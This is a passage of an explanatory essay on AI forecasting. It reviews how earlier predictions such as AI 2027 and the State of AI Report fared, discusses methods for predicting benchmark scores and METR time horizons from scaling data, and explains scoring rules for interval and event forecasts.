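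- AI's contribution to the speed of software research was far behind, with a score of 17%. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The choice of method moves the forecast start of the rapid year by several months.

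In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace of AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, with about 75% as a working figure. This doesn't show that progress sped up relative to the scenario, because the graders had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a poor result on SWE-bench. The scenario described early 2026 well, but it wrongly predicted that China would have brought its AI companies together by the middle of the year.

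The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Readers can't judge this 48% hit rate without a stated probability for each prediction, because it would be impressive for long shots but poor for safe bets.

### Do events lag behind scores?

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, pushed back its date for "weakly general AI" between 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. By July 2026 the date was August 2028. Progress has also been slower than AI 2027 predicted, and the panel underestimated test scores. Together, these results could suggest that AI keeps getting better at tests faster than it changes anything else.

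Studies of rejected code and unreleased software show that the problem with benchmarks is real, but the record of forecasts is only weak evidence for it. Forecasters also underestimated results other than benchmark scores. Revenue grew about twice as much as they expected, and the Olympiad result surprised the 2022 experts more than any of the three benchmarks did. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it.

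The contrast is at least partly due to who made the forecasts. The institute's experts expected slow progress and were surprised by how fast scores rose, while the AI Futures Project expected very fast progress and was too optimistic about both SWE-bench scores and events.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse at predicting real-world effects partly because they had fewer good data series to extrapolate. Benchmarks often come with a chart of past scores, but few people had a useful series on biological risk or public concern.

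The Metaculus date could also have moved later without any bad news. Suppose forecasters think an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, which makes their median wait 3.1 years. If a year passes without the event and they learn nothing else, the wait is still 3.1 years, so their date moves a year later. If the date moves later by less than a year, their median wait has shortened.

According to Alexander, the question also requires a single system to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to judges. Better exam scores can't bring the forecast date forward if forecasters think another requirement will take longest, or that nobody will organise the test.

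Even a real change in a combined forecast can come from a change in who took part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore follows individuals. During 2025, several AI Futures researchers moved their AGI dates later. Two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026, so for those two, at least, the later dates didn't reflect a settled view of what rising scores mean.

### Predicting a single task from scale

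Forecasters could link scores to events more reliably if they could predict how a future model will do at a particular task. AI developers can already predict pretraining loss quite well. This measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along a smooth curve as companies add data and computing power. Specific "downstream" abilities, such as answering science questions, are much harder to predict, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) notes.

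Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 45% but one tempting wrong answer 50%. The larger model predicts the correct text better, but the score on the question falls from 1 to 0.

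Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews attempts to fix this. Predicting performance from loss works much better if the training data stay the same, even when researchers change the model's size or design. This helps a developer plan a larger version of its own model. It is much less helpful for comparing companies, because they train on different data and seldom reveal what they used.

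Another response is to stop assuming a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many openly available models to predict how accuracy develops. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The network also worked on types of model that were not in its training data. But it needs a model's earlier accuracy and detailed losses from training, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

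### Predicting one benchmark from others

Outsiders do have benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They first reduced each model's scores on a few standard benchmarks to a small number of principal components, then used these to predict its score on a different task:

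$$\text{score}(m) = \sigma(w_1 s_{m1} + w_2 s_{m2} + w_3 s_{m3} + c)$$

- $s_{m1}$, $s_{m2}$ and $s_{m3}$ are model $m$'s values on three components.
- $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and $c$ are numbers fitted separately for each task.
- $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that the ECI also uses.

Model families can differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power, but the method assumes that capability translates into task performance in the same way for all of them. Kearns explains that the researchers fitted the curves only to weaker models and used them to predict stronger ones. These predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size. They worked for some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly, and for GPT-4's performance as an agent.

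Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six related methods on the past results of 38 models. They then used one of the methods to forecast future scores, predicting Elo ratings from release dates and benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The actual figure was 80.9%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because it didn't allow for models that use more computing power on each answer.

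AI Digest's forecasters had predicted 88%, so a statistical method and a crowd made almost the same mistake. The benchmark may be part of the reason. OpenAI's audit found faults in problems worth 16.4% of the score, and such faults can make a forecast miss the score even if it is right about capability. Epoch AI doubts that faults explain the shortfall. It cites other analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

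Zhu's test of whether several factors predict better than one is stricter than the original method in one respect, because it works out the factors without the benchmark to be predicted. Any number of factors from two to five predicted slightly better than one. But when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data. Hiding all four would be closer to forecasting performance on a kind of work that nobody has tested yet.

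*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for systematic differences between families of models and for correlations between benchmarks. This addresses a likely source of error in forecasts for a new model from a company with unusual training methods. Claude models, for example, do better at software than their overall scores imply.

### Estimating a time horizon before METR does

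METR takes time to test each model, so in February 2026 one analyst tried to estimate the horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks. The analyst added four tests to the ECI's data and used ten demanding benchmarks to estimate capability. The analyst then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for eight models METR had already measured.

Followers on Twitter had guessed 8.7 hours for Codex and 7.9 for Opus. The calculation gave a similar figure for Codex but a far higher one for Opus, mainly because Opus scored very well on ARC-AGI-2. The analyst suspected both companies had published only their more flattering results, and guessed 8.25 hours for Codex and 8.7 for Opus.

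Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding this one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder. In the new calculation, Codex was slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini led both with 11 hours.

The estimates moved so much because few models had been run on the new tests, and because the conversion to hours magnifies small changes. In Ho and colleagues' formula, raising a model's capability by 0.1 units, about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, lengthens its horizon by 45%. If a test proves a little easier than first estimated, the horizon of a model whose estimate depended on it can fall by hours.

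METR's figure for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was well above the analyst's guess. But that figure depends too heavily on a few tasks to be a good basis for judging the method. A fair test would be to publish estimates for perhaps 20 models in advance and compare the errors with the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

### One index, several measures or direct forecasts

One option for forecasters who know all this is to keep a single index and give it wide error bars. Ho and colleagues make the best case for this. A single index allows a long series, and their test forecast from September 2024 came close. The AI Futures Project also now shows the ECI by default in its forecasting model. But we could predict the index perfectly and still not know what AI will be able to do, and the error bars usually don't include uncertainty about the scale.

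An index forecast is easy to score if the forecaster fixes the version of the index in advance. Checking how often the intervals contain the result isn't enough, since anyone can succeed by making them enormous. A standard penalty for an 80% interval from $l$ to $u$ is

$$(u - l) + 10d$$

where $d$ is how far the result falls outside the interval. If the index reaches 178, a forecast of 165 to 175 gets a penalty of $10 + 10 \times 3 = 40$, and a forecast of 160 to 180 gets 20. The wider interval wins here, but it would have lost if the result had been 170.

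Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. prefer to see several measures side by side. This keeps weaknesses visible, such as the score of zero for long-term memory, and lets readers apply their own weights. But it also makes it easier to pick the measure that suits one's argument, and someone who needs a single date still has to combine the measures.

To forecast automated coding, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines these measures, giving coding uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue. In a simplified version of the forecast, the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 times, that the doubling time is 5 months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20 times. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift were now 1.2 times, it would take 33 months.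 The threshold for an automated coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizons, but today's uplift is much harder to measure.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement should add only a little confidence, because he chose the inputs for all three and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. If three estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is $\sqrt{(1 + 2\rho)/3}$ times that of one estimate. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 7% if their correlation is 0.8. Forecasters can test whether the extra measures help by recording the prediction from each one, as well as the combined prediction, and seeing which comes closest over many questions.

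The remaining option is to forecast concrete events directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and the State of AI Report do. Nobody has to decide what a point on an index is worth, and a question can be about exactly what a government or company needs to know. The forecasts are also simple to score. One common rule gives a forecaster a score of $-\log_2 p$ when an event happens, where $p$ is the probability they gave it. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters would score 5.4 and experts 3.5. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average score over many questions, including ones about events that don't happen, and the comparison should include a simple extension of the trend.

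Important events are rare and may take decades to resolve, and accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. Alexander notes that Grace's 2016 respondents gave a median of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when asked about every occupation.

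Some questions also depend on someone's later judgment. AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating had no answer because the company dropped the category. The institute's panel had to predict what share of its own members would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out that someone 51% sure and someone 99% sure that the share would be 30% should both answer "30%". That answer is a predicted share of the panel, so it would be a mistake to score it as the probability that the scenario will happen.

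Conditional forecasts are meant to connect measures to events. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen to AI progress and society if models achieved certain results on evaluations. The forecasters had to say what they thought a score implied before any model had reached it. Their forecasts can be graded for accuracy only if a model reaches that score.
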